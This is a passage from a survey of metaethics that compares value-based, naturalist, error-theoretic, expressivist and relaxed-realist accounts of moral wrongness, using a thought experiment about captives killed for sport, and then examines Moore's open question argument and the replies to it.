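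A theory of wrongness needs more than a theory of value, though. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, notes that Lewis called his view "subjectivism with bells and whistles" but rejected the idea that everyday morality is a matter of producing the best outcomes. A person who valued captives' lives might kill one captive to prevent two other killings. A rule against doing so needs an explanation that the definition does not supply.

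### Ends and standpoints

When we say that a dropped stone ought to hit the ground in three seconds, we mean only that it is likely to. The *Boston Review* essay sets this use of the word aside because we don't blame a stone that takes longer. Stephen Finlay argues in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014) that the moral "ought" has the same meaning, used in relation to an end. A detective who remarks that a burglar ought to wear gloves need not want him to escape. The detective means, roughly, that if the burglar is to escape detection, he is more likely to wear gloves than not.

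An act is wrong relative to an end if and only if, for the end to be achieved, the agent ought not to do it.

In moral talk, the end might be to prevent needless suffering. Speakers usually leave this end unstated because they assume their listeners share it. When they know their listeners don't, leaving it unstated is a way of insisting on it. Values enter this account only through the choice of end. Whether killing captives frustrates that end is an ordinary fact that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

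Constructivists start from the point of view of someone deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on constructivism traces the term to John Rawls's 1980 lectures reinterpreting Kant. Street defends a Humean version.

> An act is wrong for a person if and only if a ban on it follows from her own values, once those are coherent and she has the non-moral facts right.

In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) prefers what she calls the practical standpoint characterisation of constructivism to the usual one, which defines the view by a procedure such as a hypothetical agreement. On the practical standpoint characterisation, whether an act is wrong for a person depends on what follows from that person's values. A prediction of what the person would say after thinking hard is only a guide to what follows.

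Christine Korsgaard defends a Kantian version, on which the starting values do not matter.

> An act is wrong if and only if it violates a principle to which anyone who values anything is already committed.

Korsgaard argues that a person who acts for reasons treats some of her ends as worth pursuing, and that her own capacity to set ends, which Kant called humanity, makes them so. She concludes that anyone who values anything must value humanity, in other people as well as in herself. As *Philosophy Etc* summarises her view, humanity has value even if we do not value it now, because working out what our present values commit us to would lead us to value it. Critics often attack the step from oneself to others, since I could treat my humanity as the source of my reasons and yours as the source of yours. According to Walden, Korsgaard and Street disagree about whether practical reasoning as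 such commits people to anything substantive. Korsgaard thinks it yields specific duties, while Street thinks it yields no moral conclusions.

Constructivists have often neglected to say what moral words mean. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) warn that constructivism might collapse into a better-known view when its defenders are pressed on this, and they try to supply the missing account, starting from Street's work.

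### What dependence on values explains

It would be strange to agree that stealing is wrong but have no inclination to stop shoplifting. Smith's puzzle is that moral judgements seem to express beliefs, yet people who make them seem to have some motive to act accordingly. Motives require desires, and a belief about the world, such as the belief that there is free beer at the pub, does not normally bring any particular desire with it.

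If the belief is about what you would desire after reasoning well, the puzzle is easier to solve. Someone who thinks that she would want to stay away from the games if she thought it through, but feels no pull to stay away, has desires that don't fit her own belief. Smith allows that exhaustion, despair or depression can stop anyone from wanting what she judges good. Lewis puts even more conditions on the connection between value and desire. If something is a value, and someone is one of us and in ideal conditions, then he will value it. He will desire it if his desires are the ones he wants to have, and he will pursue it if no other desire outweighs this one. Lewis thought that "nothing less iffy would be credible", but that it was even less credible that there was no connection at all.

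These accounts also need no extra kind of fact. Lewis says that his theory uses only things we have to believe in anyway, and reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. Heathwood (2013) says in *Reductionism in Ethics* that reductions also explain supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, because on a reduction the moral facts are some of the non-moral ones. A philosopher who identifies wrongness with the infliction of needless suffering can claim both advantages, but has more difficulty explaining why believing that an act is wrong should motivate anybody.

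On this view, moral knowledge is partly self-knowledge. On Lewis's account, you find out whether something is a value by imagining it as fully as you can and noticing whether you value it. This fits the way people often change their minds. A film about one captive's last day might turn a spectator against the games without teaching him any new principle. The account also allows for error, since he may imagine badly or misread his reaction. Introspection helps less on Firth's account, because nobody has ever been an ideal observer, and on Harman's, because finding out what other people have tacitly agreed to is closer to anthropology.

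### The arena, account by account

| Account | Whose values count | Is the killing wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | The speaker's | Yes when the visitor is speaking, no when an organiser is |
| Implicit agreement | Those that the judge and the agent share | Not wrong of the organisers, though the visitor may call it terrible |
| Ideal observer | Any ideal observer's | Yes, if every such observer would disapprove |
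| Ideal adviser | Those on which all fully rational selves agree | Yes, if reason itself requires concern for the captives; otherwise no |
| Dispositional theory | Those of the speaker and people disposed like her | Yes when the visitor is speaking, no when an organiser is |
| End-relational "ought" | The end that the speaker has in view | Yes relative to sparing people terror, no relative to honouring the games |
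| Humean constructivism | The organisers' own, made coherent | No |
| Kantian constructivism | Those implied by valuing anything at all | Yes |

Of these accounts, only Korsgaard's condemns the killing unconditionally, and it does so by denying that the case is possible as described. She has to say that the organisers, and the captives who endorse the games, have failed to see what their own values commit them to, even though the case supposes that they have thought the matter through. Smith would probably say the same. Street allows that such cases are possible, and accepts that her account does not condemn an imaginary Caligula who enjoys torture and whose values are perfectly consistent.

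The verdict of Firth's observer is harder to predict than it seems. He would probably recoil when he vividly imagined the spear, but he would imagine the crowd's delight and the captives' approval just as vividly. Firth requires him to be otherwise normal, but the people of the arena are normal by local standards and know exactly what dying there is like.

If the verdict depends on the speaker's values, the visitor can still condemn the games, campaign against them and rescue captives, but she cannot claim that the organisers are saying something false when they call the games permissible.

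### Fixing the standard to our actual values

Suppose a drug in the water gives the visitor and everyone at home the organisers' values, so firmly that reflection would never remove them. It seems absurd that the games would then become permissible. Lewis denies that his theory quite implies this, but admits that it "comes too close for comfort".

One remedy copies a common treatment of colour, on which red things are disposed to look a certain way to normal human perceivers. If everyone's eyes changed tomorrow, many of us would say that tomatoes were still red but no longer looked red, because "red" refers to how things affect perceivers *as they actually are*. Philosophers call this rigidifying, after Saul Kripke's term "rigid" for a word that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. On the rigidified account of wrongness, an act is wrong if and only if we, as we actually are,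 would be disposed under ideal conditions to value people's not doing it. The visitor can now truly say that the games would be wrong even if she and everyone else came to love them, because she is judging the drugged world by the values she has today.

The organisers can use the same formula to say, truly, that the games would be fine even if a drug made everyone squeamish. And if the visitor does drink the water, she will then call the games permissible, meaning by her new actual values, and what she says will be as true as what she said before. Smith had noticed the problem. I may dislike selfish people and also dislike myself in any possible world where I am selfish. But in one of those worlds, I dislike the person I am here for caring about justice. Each attitude looks odd beside the other, and neither is less arbitrary. Lewis also thought that rigidifying made the worry harder to express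 but did not remove it.

López de Sa points out another problem. If "good" refers to what we value as we actually are, then in a world where our values had changed, some things would be good although nobody there would desire them, even after ideal reflection and with a strong will. The link between value and motivation would then hold only by luck, and that link was the best reason for thinking that value depends on attitudes.

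He would rather not rigidify. He thinks that if our sense of humour changed completely, *The Simpsons* would no longer be funny, and that goodness works the same way. He values a friend's lie, for example, but says that if he were stricter about honesty and did not value it, the lie would not be good. This is easy to accept about a small lie between friends, but harder to accept about the arena, because most people's first thought about the drugged world is that something terrible has happened to its inhabitants' judgement.

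### Whether reflection converges

Idealised values can settle what is wrong for everybody only if different people's idealised values agree. Harman doubts that they do, because what it is rational for someone to accept depends partly on what she already accepts, and people start out accepting very different things. His example is cruelty to animals. By Brandt's account, the Hopi condemned it less strongly than middle-class Americans did, and the difference did not seem to come from ignorance or irrationality on either side.

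Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls non-convergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Either nothing is a value, because nothing would win everyone's approval, or things are values for some people and not for others. Egan prefers the relativist option. Smith would rather keep our ordinary concept, on which moral reasons would convince any rational creature. He points out that we do not dismiss moral differences the way we do a preference for Turner over Pollock. But he says this shows only how we *think* of morality. If no principles of the required kind are valid, every judgement that an act is right is strictly false unless we revise the concept, and he mentions a relativist version as one possible revision.

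Adding requirements to the ideal conditions would make agreement more likely. If every ideal observer is compassionate, all of them will presumably condemn the games. But if observers count as ideal only when they have the right moral attitudes, the formula means only that wrong acts are those good people disapprove of, which is true but explains nothing. López de Sa rules out such definitions by requiring a substantial description of the judges, not one that amounts to "whichever people would get it right".

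Firth can reply that none of his observer's qualities is openly moral. Having no personal stake is a psychological condition that we can describe without using the word "fair". But it is difficult to explain why we should defer to this observer rather than to a partisan one. If the answer is that impartiality is the right attitude for judging other people's lives, a moral standard has guided the definition even though the definition doesn't mention it.

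Smith meets the charge more directly. One of his principles of reason is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is to that extent desirable. He compares this with the principle that we should take the means to our ends, which hardly anyone accuses of smuggling in morality. Every justification, he says, eventually rests on something that has no further justification, even the justification for saying that seven and five make twelve, and that need not make it arbitrary. The comparison with means and ends is inexact, because a person who never took the means to her ends could hardly act at all, whereas the organisers schedule the games, train the fighters and sell the seats without caring about the captives' pain.

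Lewis and Street avoid the charge by idealising very little. Vivid imagination and coherence do not presuppose any moral view, so they might not change the organisers' minds.

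## Positions that accept neither description

The philosopher who identifies wrongness with inflicting needless suffering accepts neither description, and other naturalists have developed fuller theories than hers. Some philosophers accept neither because they doubt that any act has a property of wrongness.

### Goodness and health

The Cornell realists, named after the university where Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon taught, accept the comparison that Shafer-Landau's reviewer drew between wrongness and pain, and conclude that wrongness, like pain, is natural. Oliveira and Perrine set out the reasoning in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*. We can predict that an injured runner will stop because he is in pain, whatever is happening in his nerves. Without the idea of pain, we could not see what he has in common with other injured runners. Sturgeon thinks we have the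 same kind of reason to accept moral properties, because Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, and therefore why we believe he was depraved. Oliveira and Perrine doubt that such explanations reveal what exists in the way scientific ones do. This issue also matters to the dispute about moral knowledge.

Cornell realists do not commit to defining moral words in non-moral terms. If someone asks which natural property goodness is, they can answer "goodness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a complete reply, because a property can be studied scientifically even if only a moral word refers to it.

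In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd explains what goodness consists of by comparing it to health. Health has no short definition, but the features of a healthy body tend to occur together because each helps sustain the others. Medical researchers discover which features these are, sometimes with surprising results, and some borderline cases have no answer. Boyd calls such a group of features a homeostatic cluster, after the processes that keep a body stable.

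On Boyd's account, a cluster of goods that satisfy important human needs defines moral goodness. Some of these needs are physical, and others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, artistic and intellectual expression, and recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another, and mutual respect, democracy, education, customs and rules of courtesy help hold them together. An act is good to the extent that it fosters these goods or strengthens what unites them. Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. Economy, comfort and performance can conflict, but a good engineer balances them, and better technology allows more of each.

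On this view, history provides evidence about morality. Boyd thinks that people could see the full moral peculiarity of slavery only after the first experiments in democracy. He also explains how people can know a lot about goodness while being badly wrong about its source, just as biologists before Darwin learned a great deal of anatomy even though nearly all of them credited God with designing animals.

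Boyd also explains how the organisers could be mistaken about goodness rather than talking about something else. He thinks a word refers to whatever regulates its use over time, so that what people say with it tends to become true of that thing. That is how "water" could refer to H2O before there was any chemistry. If human needs have regulated the arena society's word for "good", the organisers and the visitor are talking about the same thing, and the organisers are wrong about it. If something else has regulated the word, they may be talking about different things, and the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment relies on this possibility.

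The captives lose every good on Boyd's list at once, so the killing does very badly by his standard. In the essay he leaves obligation aside, as something to derive from goodness, so calling the killing *wrong* takes a further step. An organiser could also object that customs and rituals help hold the goods together, and that the games do this for his society. Boyd would have to treat this as a serious empirical claim. A festival without deaths could probably do the same, but the visitor would need to know something about the society to be sure.

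### Railton's social point of view

In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton, another naturalist, defines rightness itself. He starts with the ordinary idea that it is rational to take efficient means to one's ends, then asks what would be rational from the standpoint of everyone together.

> An act is wrong to the extent that it departs from what would be rational if the interests of everyone affected counted equally, under full and vivid information.

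For Railton, a person's interests can differ from what she wants. His example is a dehydrated traveller who craves milk when clear liquids would do him more good. Clear liquids are good for the traveller because he would want his actual self to want them if he knew all about his condition.

Railton argues that an "ought" can state a fact. After a roof collapses under snow, a builder may say that the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight, not two by six, meaning that a roof of that design needs the thicker rafters to hold that much snow. The "ought" is informative because everyone takes the purpose of a roof for granted. Similarly, a society that ignores some group's interests has a potential for unrest, which may appear as alienation, low morale or weakened authority. Railton says that this potential can exist while every member still believes the society is just, and can help explain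 why some of them later stop believing it.

He does not think such pressure always succeeds. Plantation slavery in the New World, for example, appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. The arena society might never face such pressure, but its practice would be wrong even if no one rebelled, because it neglects the captives' interests.

Railton's account is closer to the value-based ones than Boyd's is, because it makes a person's interests depend on what she would want for herself with full information. His social standpoint also resembles Firth's ideal observer, but he holds that the games are wrong because of what the captives lose, whereas Firth holds that they are wrong because the observer disapproves of them. Railton describes moral properties as "objective, though relational". Because he relies on hypothetical attitudes, he may not qualify as a realist under the strictest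 definition of stance-independence. But those attitudes concern people's own lives, and nobody's view of the games, informed or not, settles whether the games are wrong.

Railton would compare a captive's interest in living with a spectator's interest in the show by asking which would matter more to us if we were in each person's place. The captive's interest plainly matters more than one spectator's, but his theory adds interests up, so those of fifty thousand spectators might together outweigh it. Railton mentions that a similar theory could give some weight to how benefits are distributed, and that his historical evidence is too coarse to choose between close rivals. A naturalist who chooses the distributive version because it protects the captives seems to be relying on a moral conviction, though Boyd would say that scientists rely on trained judgement in much the same way.

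The main difficulty with Railton's view is that it allows a rational person to lack any reason to do what he ought. Railton uses the example of Hume's sensible knave, who cheats whenever it benefits him. The knave can agree that his attitude is unjust and still ask, "But what is that to me?" Railton admits that reason alone may not give him an answer. He holds that the knave still ought to be just, as someone ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of his ends or interests. Railton adds that a teacher of his described moral realism as the question whether the universe cares what we do. Railton says that if moral realism were about that, we should give it up with relief. Parfit thought that naturalists were no longer talking about morality at all.

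### Error theory

Error theorists agree with non-naturalists about what wrongness would have to be, and think that nothing is wrong.

Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, introduces the idea with two older mistakes. European explorers in the South Pacific encountered the concept of *tapu*, a kind of forbiddenness involving pollution that can pass from objects to people and that washing can sometimes remove. The islanders agreed about which things were *tapu* and used the word without trouble, but nothing has that kind of uncleanliness. Likewise, European chemists of the time could point to any flame and say that phlogiston, a substance supposedly stored in combustible bodies, was escaping from it, but phlogiston does not exist.

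An error theory must claim that a word commits its users to something and that nothing in the world fits that commitment. Some commitments are negotiable, as when we discover that whales are not fish and go on talking about whales. Joyce uses translation to test whether a commitment is non-negotiable. If we met people who used a word like "phlogiston" but denied that the stuff was stored in bodies or released by burning, we would not translate their word as "phlogiston".

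J. L. Mackie, who named the theory, applied this to morality in 1977. He thought that ordinary uses of "good" refer to requirements somebody imposes, as when we call a chess move good because players want to win, while the moral use refers to requirements nobody has imposed. *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a lecture handout, quotes his claim that a wrong act would need to have "not-to-be-doneness somehow built into it". He argued that such a feature would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need an equally strange faculty to detect it. This is the standard reading, though *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes it. Joyce prefers to argue from reasons. According to a review of *The Myth of Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that moral claims essentially imply categorical reasons, but that all reasons depend on a person's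 interests and desires.

Joyce points out that opponents of the error theory often support part of it. Those who defend objective requirements usually also argue that moral talk involves such requirements, which supports the error theorist's claim about meaning. Those who deny that moral talk involves objective requirements often agree that such requirements would be bizarre, which supports the error theorist's claim about the world. This gives the error theorist a tactical advantage but isn't evidence for the theory, because each critic can still be right about the point on which they oppose it.

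The claim about meaning is the more vulnerable. David Lewis held that something can deserve a name if it fits well enough, even if it doesn't fit perfectly. If people came to believe that the organisers had no reason to stop unless they cared, they might stop calling the games wrong, as chemists stopped talking about phlogiston, or they might keep calling them wrong and give up one belief about wrongness. Railton expects the second. Most people probably would keep calling the games wrong, but Joyce could say that they had changed the subject or were pretending, and ordinary speakers have not had to decide in advance which commitments are essential.

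In the arena case, the error theorist holds that neither the visitor who calls the killing wrong nor the organiser who calls it permissible says anything true. According to the handout, error theory does not imply that everything is permitted, because on this view there is no such thing as permissibility either. An error theorist can hate the games, try to stop them, and truly say that the captives are terrified, but she cannot truly say that their terror makes the killing wrong. This is a serious drawback for anyone more certain about the arena than about the nature of reasons.

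### Expressivism

Expressivists think that to call an act wrong is to voice an attitude towards it, much as a groan voices pain, rather than to report that one has the attitude. On this view the visitor is condemning the killing, whereas simple subjectivists think she is saying something about herself. If "wrong" does not purport to describe anything, people who use it are not misdescribing anything.

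Allan Gibbard developed the idea in terms of norms and plans. He argued in his 1990 book that to think an act wrong is, roughly, to accept norms that make guilt appropriate for the person who does it and anger appropriate for others. He later described judgements about what to do as plans. We can plan for situations we will never face, such as being Caesar at the Rubicon, so the visitor can decide what to do if she were an arena official, and can disagree with the official who plans otherwise.

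Simon Blackburn gives the main argument for the view in *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023). When people learn of an atrocity, they go straight from the facts to horror. The realist inserts a moral property between the two, which Blackburn calls a fifth wheel. Horror at cruelty helps people trust one another and prevent atrocities, so it is easy to see why they have it. It is harder to say why anyone would need beliefs about a wrongness that exists independently of people's attitudes, or what would go badly if those beliefs were mistaken.

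Joyce objects that moral talk looks and behaves like assertion. If a member of a hospital ethics committee gave her opinions as cheers and grunts, her colleagues would be confused. Peter Geach raised a more precise objection. A person can say "If the games are wrong, then selling tickets to them is wrong" without condemning the games. But "the games are wrong" must mean the same thing in that sentence as it does on its own, or we could not combine the conditional with the statement that the games are wrong to infer that selling tickets is wrong.

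Blackburn answers that such sentences voice an attitude towards combinations of attitudes. Someone who condemns the games but approves of selling tickets has what he calls a fracture in their attitudes, and a speaker who uses the "if" sentence condemns that fracture. Critics reply that people can have attitudes that someone deplores without contradicting themselves. The person who approves of selling tickets seems to have made a mistake in logic, and Blackburn's account has to explain why.

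Blackburn calls himself a quasi-realist because he wants expressivists to be able to say nearly everything that realists say, including that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, breaks Blackburn's method into four steps, which can be applied to the claim that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it. First, Blackburn reads this as the claim that kicking dogs wouldn't be wrong if we didn't disapprove of it. Second, he identifies the state of mind this claim expresses, which is roughly a willingness to let people kick dogs wherever nobody objects. Third, he identifies the state of mind its denial expresses. Fourth, he notes that both are moral attitudes, since in his words "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing," and he rejects the willingness as repugnant and endorses the denial.

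He can treat the drugged world in the same way, since the visitor can condemn the games there too. On the rigidified formula, our actual dispositions are part of what makes those games wrong, which Blackburn denies. In *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, Sinclair says that the pain makes torture wrong, as Sepielli said in the case of the dog. Only our judgements depend on our attitudes, and that is harmless. If our attitudes changed, we would call different things wrong, but it doesn't follow that different things would be wrong.

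Critics usually reply that Blackburn has ignored a second sense of the question, asked from outside morality, and that in this sense his theory implies that wrongness does depend on us. Berker objects to an earlier step in the argument. Suppose that acts are required if and only if they maximise happiness, and that maximising happiness is what makes them required. Then if a required act were not required, it would not maximise happiness. But being required is not why it maximises happiness. So "because" means more than "if not, then not", and Blackburn has explained only the latter. Berker thinks expressivists can fix this by starting from the "because" in "she dislikes him because he lies", which gives the basis of an attitude. Sinclair's account of torture fits this approach well.

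But the better the repairs, the harder it is to say how Blackburn differs from a realist. He says that the killing is wrong, that its wrongness does not depend on anyone's approval, and that the organisers are mistaken. He also calls these claims true, since on his view calling a claim true adds nothing to making it. In *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy* (2002), he says that there is nothing wrong with ordinary moral talk and that philosophers go wrong by demanding some further fact behind it. Lewis suspected that this made quasi-realism a form of fictionalism, in which people say things they don't believe to be literally true. Schwarz notes that the charge looks bizarre, since Blackburn means what he says, but denies that Lewis made a silly mistake.

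James Dreier, who named the problem "creeping minimalism" in 2004, proposed distinguishing the two sides by how they explain moral belief instead of by what they assert. A realist explains what it is to believe that the killing is wrong partly in terms of wrongness, which the belief is about. Blackburn explains it in terms of horror, condemnation and what they lead people to do. This separates the two views, though neither the visitor nor the organisers would notice the difference from what the two philosophers said in the arena.

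### Truths that add nothing to the world

T. M. Scanlon and, in his later work, Derek Parfit reach a similar position from the realist side. Like Enoch, they accept that there are irreducible truths about reasons, but they deny that these truths require any strange property in the universe. Their view, often called relaxed realism, is the best known form of the quietism Enoch rejects.

Scanlon's *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014) divides inquiry into domains, such as mathematics, natural science and practical reasoning, each with its own standards for settling questions. Arithmetic shows that there is a prime number between ten and twelve, and we need no further evidence from the physical world that the number eleven exists. Claims in one domain must not conflict with those in another. The claim that witches blight crops is about causes, so science can refute it, but claims about reasons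 do not compete with science in this way. Mackie's complaint that moral values would be unlike anything else in the world then seems no more damaging than the same complaint about numbers.

Scanlon's account of wrongness, from a book of 1998, has people justify their conduct to one another.

> An act is wrong if any set of principles that permitted it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject.

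Scanlon's view sounds like Milo's contract, but for Scanlon, what people can reasonably reject depends on the reasons they have, and those reasons do not come from their attitudes. Although the captives accept a principle that allows people to kill them for sport, they could reasonably reject it, because they have strong reason to want to live and the crowd's only competing reason is its entertainment. Scanlon can therefore call the games wrong without assuming that the captives would ever agree.

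The drawback is that a domain seems too easy to set up. The organisers could have a practice with its own standards for what honours the games, and it could involve no claims about causes and conflict with no science. Scanlon would answer that whether anyone should act on those standards is a question about reasons, and that no one should. This leads to the same deadlock as with the anti-moralist, which a traditional non-naturalist breaks by appealing to a real property. Parfit and Scanlon think it is a mistake to want this further support, but they will seem to have given it up to someone who became a realist to get it.

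### What each position rejects

The first description is that wrongness is irreducible and independent of what anyone values, and the second is that it consists in violating someone's values. Naturalists accept the independence but deny that it requires anything beyond facts about people and nature. Error theorists accept the first description as an account of what "wrong" means but deny that any act fits it. Expressivists reject an assumption both descriptions share, that calling an act wrong describes it. Relaxed realists accept the first description as it stands but deny that it implies the world contains something further.

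## Whether a definition of "wrong" leaves something out

Milo, Railton and the philosopher who identifies wrongness with inflicting needless suffering disagree about what wrongness is, but they all think it is just a property we can describe without moral words. Moore thought one argument refuted every such view. He gave it in section 13 of *Principia Ethica* (1903) and applied it to the value-based definition of "good" as "what we desire to desire".

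Moore admitted that this definition looks plausible at first. But if we desire to desire fame, we can still ask whether it is good that we do. If the definition were correct, we would be asking whether desiring to desire fame is one of the things we desire to desire, and Moore thought that nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind. Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* identifies Moore's unnamed opponent as Bertrand Russell, who had proposed the definition in 1897 in a paper for the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge. Moore did not name him because he kept the society's secrets. David Lewis defended a similar theory in a paper he read in 1989.

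The argument is about "good", but it works the same way for "wrong". Moore at first defined a right act as one that produces the most good, but later concluded that this definition failed for the same reason as the others.

### Moore's argument, premise by premise

Pigden finds three premises in Moore's argument. Applied to the claim that "wrong" means "violates our values", they are:

1. "This violates our values, but is it wrong?" is an open question, which someone who fully understands the words can ask without confusion.
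2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see that they do by thinking about it.
3. The meaning of a word for a property is the property it stands for, so words with different meanings stand for different properties.

A young woman might live in a village where everyone, including her, values obedience to fathers. If she refused the husband her father had chosen, she could wonder, "It violates our values, but is it wrong?" Whatever the answer, she would not be confused like someone who knew a man was a bachelor but wondered whether he was unmarried. So her question would be open. If "wrong" meant "violates our values", knowing that her refusal violated those values would settle it. The two expressions therefore differ in meaning, and if expressions with different meanings must refer to different properties, being wrong is not the property of violating our values.

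Moore thought the same would happen with any other phrase put in place of "violates our values", including "inflicts needless suffering" and "is forbidden by God". His argument does not apply to someone who stipulates a new use for "wrong", since she is not making a claim about what the word already means.

### The naturalistic fallacy

Moore accused his opponents of committing "the naturalistic fallacy", by which he meant inferring that something is good from facts about its natural properties, as when someone concludes that drinking beer is good because it is pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why this is a bad name. First, Moore thought that people who define goodness as what God commands make the same mistake, though they place God outside nature. Second, the inference is not a logical fallacy, since the drinker may be assuming that whatever is pleasant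 is good. A non-naturalist can accept that assumption, as long as she denies that being good and being pleasant are the same property.

The charge does fit some people. Pigden separates the open question from the barren tautology argument, his name for an older argument that Moore took from Henry Sidgwick. Some followers of evolutionary ethics claimed that "better" meant "more evolved", and also urged people to prefer the more evolved because it was better. But if their definition is correct, "the more evolved is better" means only that the more evolved is more evolved, which gives nobody a reason to prefer it. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, likewise concludes that Moore exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism.

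Russell and Lewis avoid this inconsistency because they do not want people to pursue whatever they desire to desire, and do not offer the definition as a reason to do so. They offer it to explain why people who think something good are usually motivated to pursue it. Pigden tentatively suggests that Moore devised the open question argument because he saw that the older argument did not work against Russell.

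### Replies to the open question

William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore had begged the question. Someone who defines "wrong" as "violates our values" believes the definition is correct, so calling it a fallacy assumes that it isn't. The same objection seems to apply to Moore's open question, since anyone who accepts the definition will deny that the question is open. Pigden thinks the objection fails, and he seems to be right about the argument as he sets it out, because we can notice that the young woman's question makes sense before we have any opinion about definitions. The problem with Moore's argument is the step from the question making sense to his conclusion.

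Two words can differ in meaning and still stand for the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. Likewise, "wrong" and "inflicts needless suffering" might differ in meaning and still stand for one property. Pigden traces this objection to a 1970 paper by Bob Durrant. It limits Moore's conclusion to the word "wrong" rather than wrongness itself. This protects Railton and the Cornell realists from Moore's argument, since they never claimed to give the meaning of a word, but it does not protect Lewis, who did.

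Frank Jackson thinks moral words can be defined in non-moral terms, but he rejects the assumption that competent speakers can always recognise a correct definition. On the account he developed with Philip Pettit, people understand a moral word if they are disposed to use it in line with certain platitudes. For "wrong", these might include the claims that we should not do what is wrong and that wrongdoers deserve blame. The correct definition is the one that best explains these platitudes, and speakers could follow them all without recognising that definition. Similarly, people who speak a language perfectly often can't tell whether they follow a given rule in a grammar book, so they could sensibly ask, "This breaks the rule, but is it ungrammatical?"

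Moore had his own reason to give up the assumption that speakers can always see when two expressions mean the same. If they could, they would learn nothing new from a correct analysis of a concept, and any analysis they learned from would be incorrect. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. As Pigden points out, Moore spent much of his career analysing concepts, so his most famous argument depends on an assumption that would have made that work pointless.

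Non-naturalists answer that the comparison with grammar is weak. Two people who agree about everything else can easily disagree about whether an act is wrong, but it is much harder to imagine them disagreeing about whether a sentence is grammatical. Non-naturalists also doubt that platitudes can identify which natural property wrongness is, as Jackson needs them to. "We should not do what is wrong" is uncontroversial but too general to do this. A platitude definite enough to single out one natural property would raise its own open question.

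### The argument as evidence

A weaker form of the argument can survive all these replies. Its defenders start from the fact that the question *seems* open to people who understand the words, which a naturalist can accept. They then claim that the best explanation is that the question *is* open.

The other positions in this dispute explain differently why the question seems open. Jackson thinks the correct definition is hidden from us. Expressivists think we can grant that an act violates our values, or has any other natural property, without condemning it, so we still have to decide whether to condemn it. Error theorists think the question seems open because "wrong" purports to refer to a special property, though no act has it. Naturalists who rely on the comparison with water think it seems open only because we don't know what wrongness is. The fact that the question seems open cannot by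 itself decide between these explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, expressivists and their allies eventually got at least as much out of Moore's argument as non-naturalists did.

Pigden's version is narrower. He thinks that if some competent speakers find it evident that a thing could violate our values without being wrong, this is evidence, though not conclusive, that "wrong" and "violates our values" differ in meaning. We have to test each definition separately, and some speakers must be able to conceive of a case that fits the definition but not the word. It is not enough for them to be unsure about the definition.

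Pigden tries this on Lewis's definition of a value as whatever we would desire to desire in ideal conditions. Martin Luther would have thought it ridiculous to let the desires of fallen human beings, however well informed, determine what is good. Luther may have been mistaken, but he was not contradicting himself. Lewis replies that such thoughts are superficial, and challenges the doubter to name a particular bad thing that ideal people would value, or a good thing that they would not. Pigden answers with a common science fiction story in which aliens watch human beings spread through the galaxy and ruin every planet they reach. It is at least conceivable that our extinction would be good, but even ideal human beings would presumably not desire to desire it.

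The arena is a harder case for the value-based account because we do not have to imagine aliens. The organisers' reflective values permit the games, and the visitor knows this when she calls the games wrong. If "wrong" meant "violates the values of the people concerned", she would be misusing the word, but the definition is much more likely to be mistaken. A definition in terms of the speaker's own idealised values is safer, because the visitor's verdict agrees with her values. To challenge that definition, she has to suppose that reflection might corrupt her.

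Even some non-naturalists reject Moore's claim that every such question is open. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right about moral fixed points, "This is killing people for sport, but is it wrong?" is closed in their sense of "wrong". But that would not define "wrong", because theft and betrayal can be wrong too.

### Parfit's normativity objection

The concepts of water and H2O are very different, yet they pick out the same thing. Derek Parfit replied that concepts still limit what a thing could turn out to be. Before anyone understood heat, it could have turned out to be the energy of moving molecules or, as earlier chemists thought, a substance, but not a shade of blue. Someone who claimed that rivers were sonnets would still be wrong if she added that she was not offering a definition. Parfit thought it was equally impossible, though much less obviously so, for a natural fact to be a normative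 one. Enoch similarly calls normative facts "just too different" from natural ones.

David Copp, a naturalist whom Parfit criticised, replied in *Normativity and reasons* (2012). He agrees that our concept of rightness rules out some identifications. Rightness could not be, for example, a rocket or a mountain lion. But he proposes that right acts conform to standards that enable a society to meet its needs, which is plainly not absurd in the same way. If understanding the word "right" were enough to exclude every natural property, we would expect the exclusion to be more obvious. Most philosophers have sided with Copp, and one journal referee called Parfit's arguments against reduction "frankly amateurish".

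Howard and Laskowski (2021), in *The World is Not Enough*, report that remark and try to rescue the objection by turning it into a dilemma for naturalists who rely on the comparison with water. On a simple version of their view, "rightness" just means whatever property the word has been causally connected to, and we learn which property that is by investigation, as we did with water. But then we would also need investigation to know that rightness is not a yellow rose. If someone tells you only that she has a friend called Bill, you can't rule out that Bill is a rose, because nothing in the name excludes it. Anyone who understands the word "rightness", however, can tell at once that rightness is not a rose.

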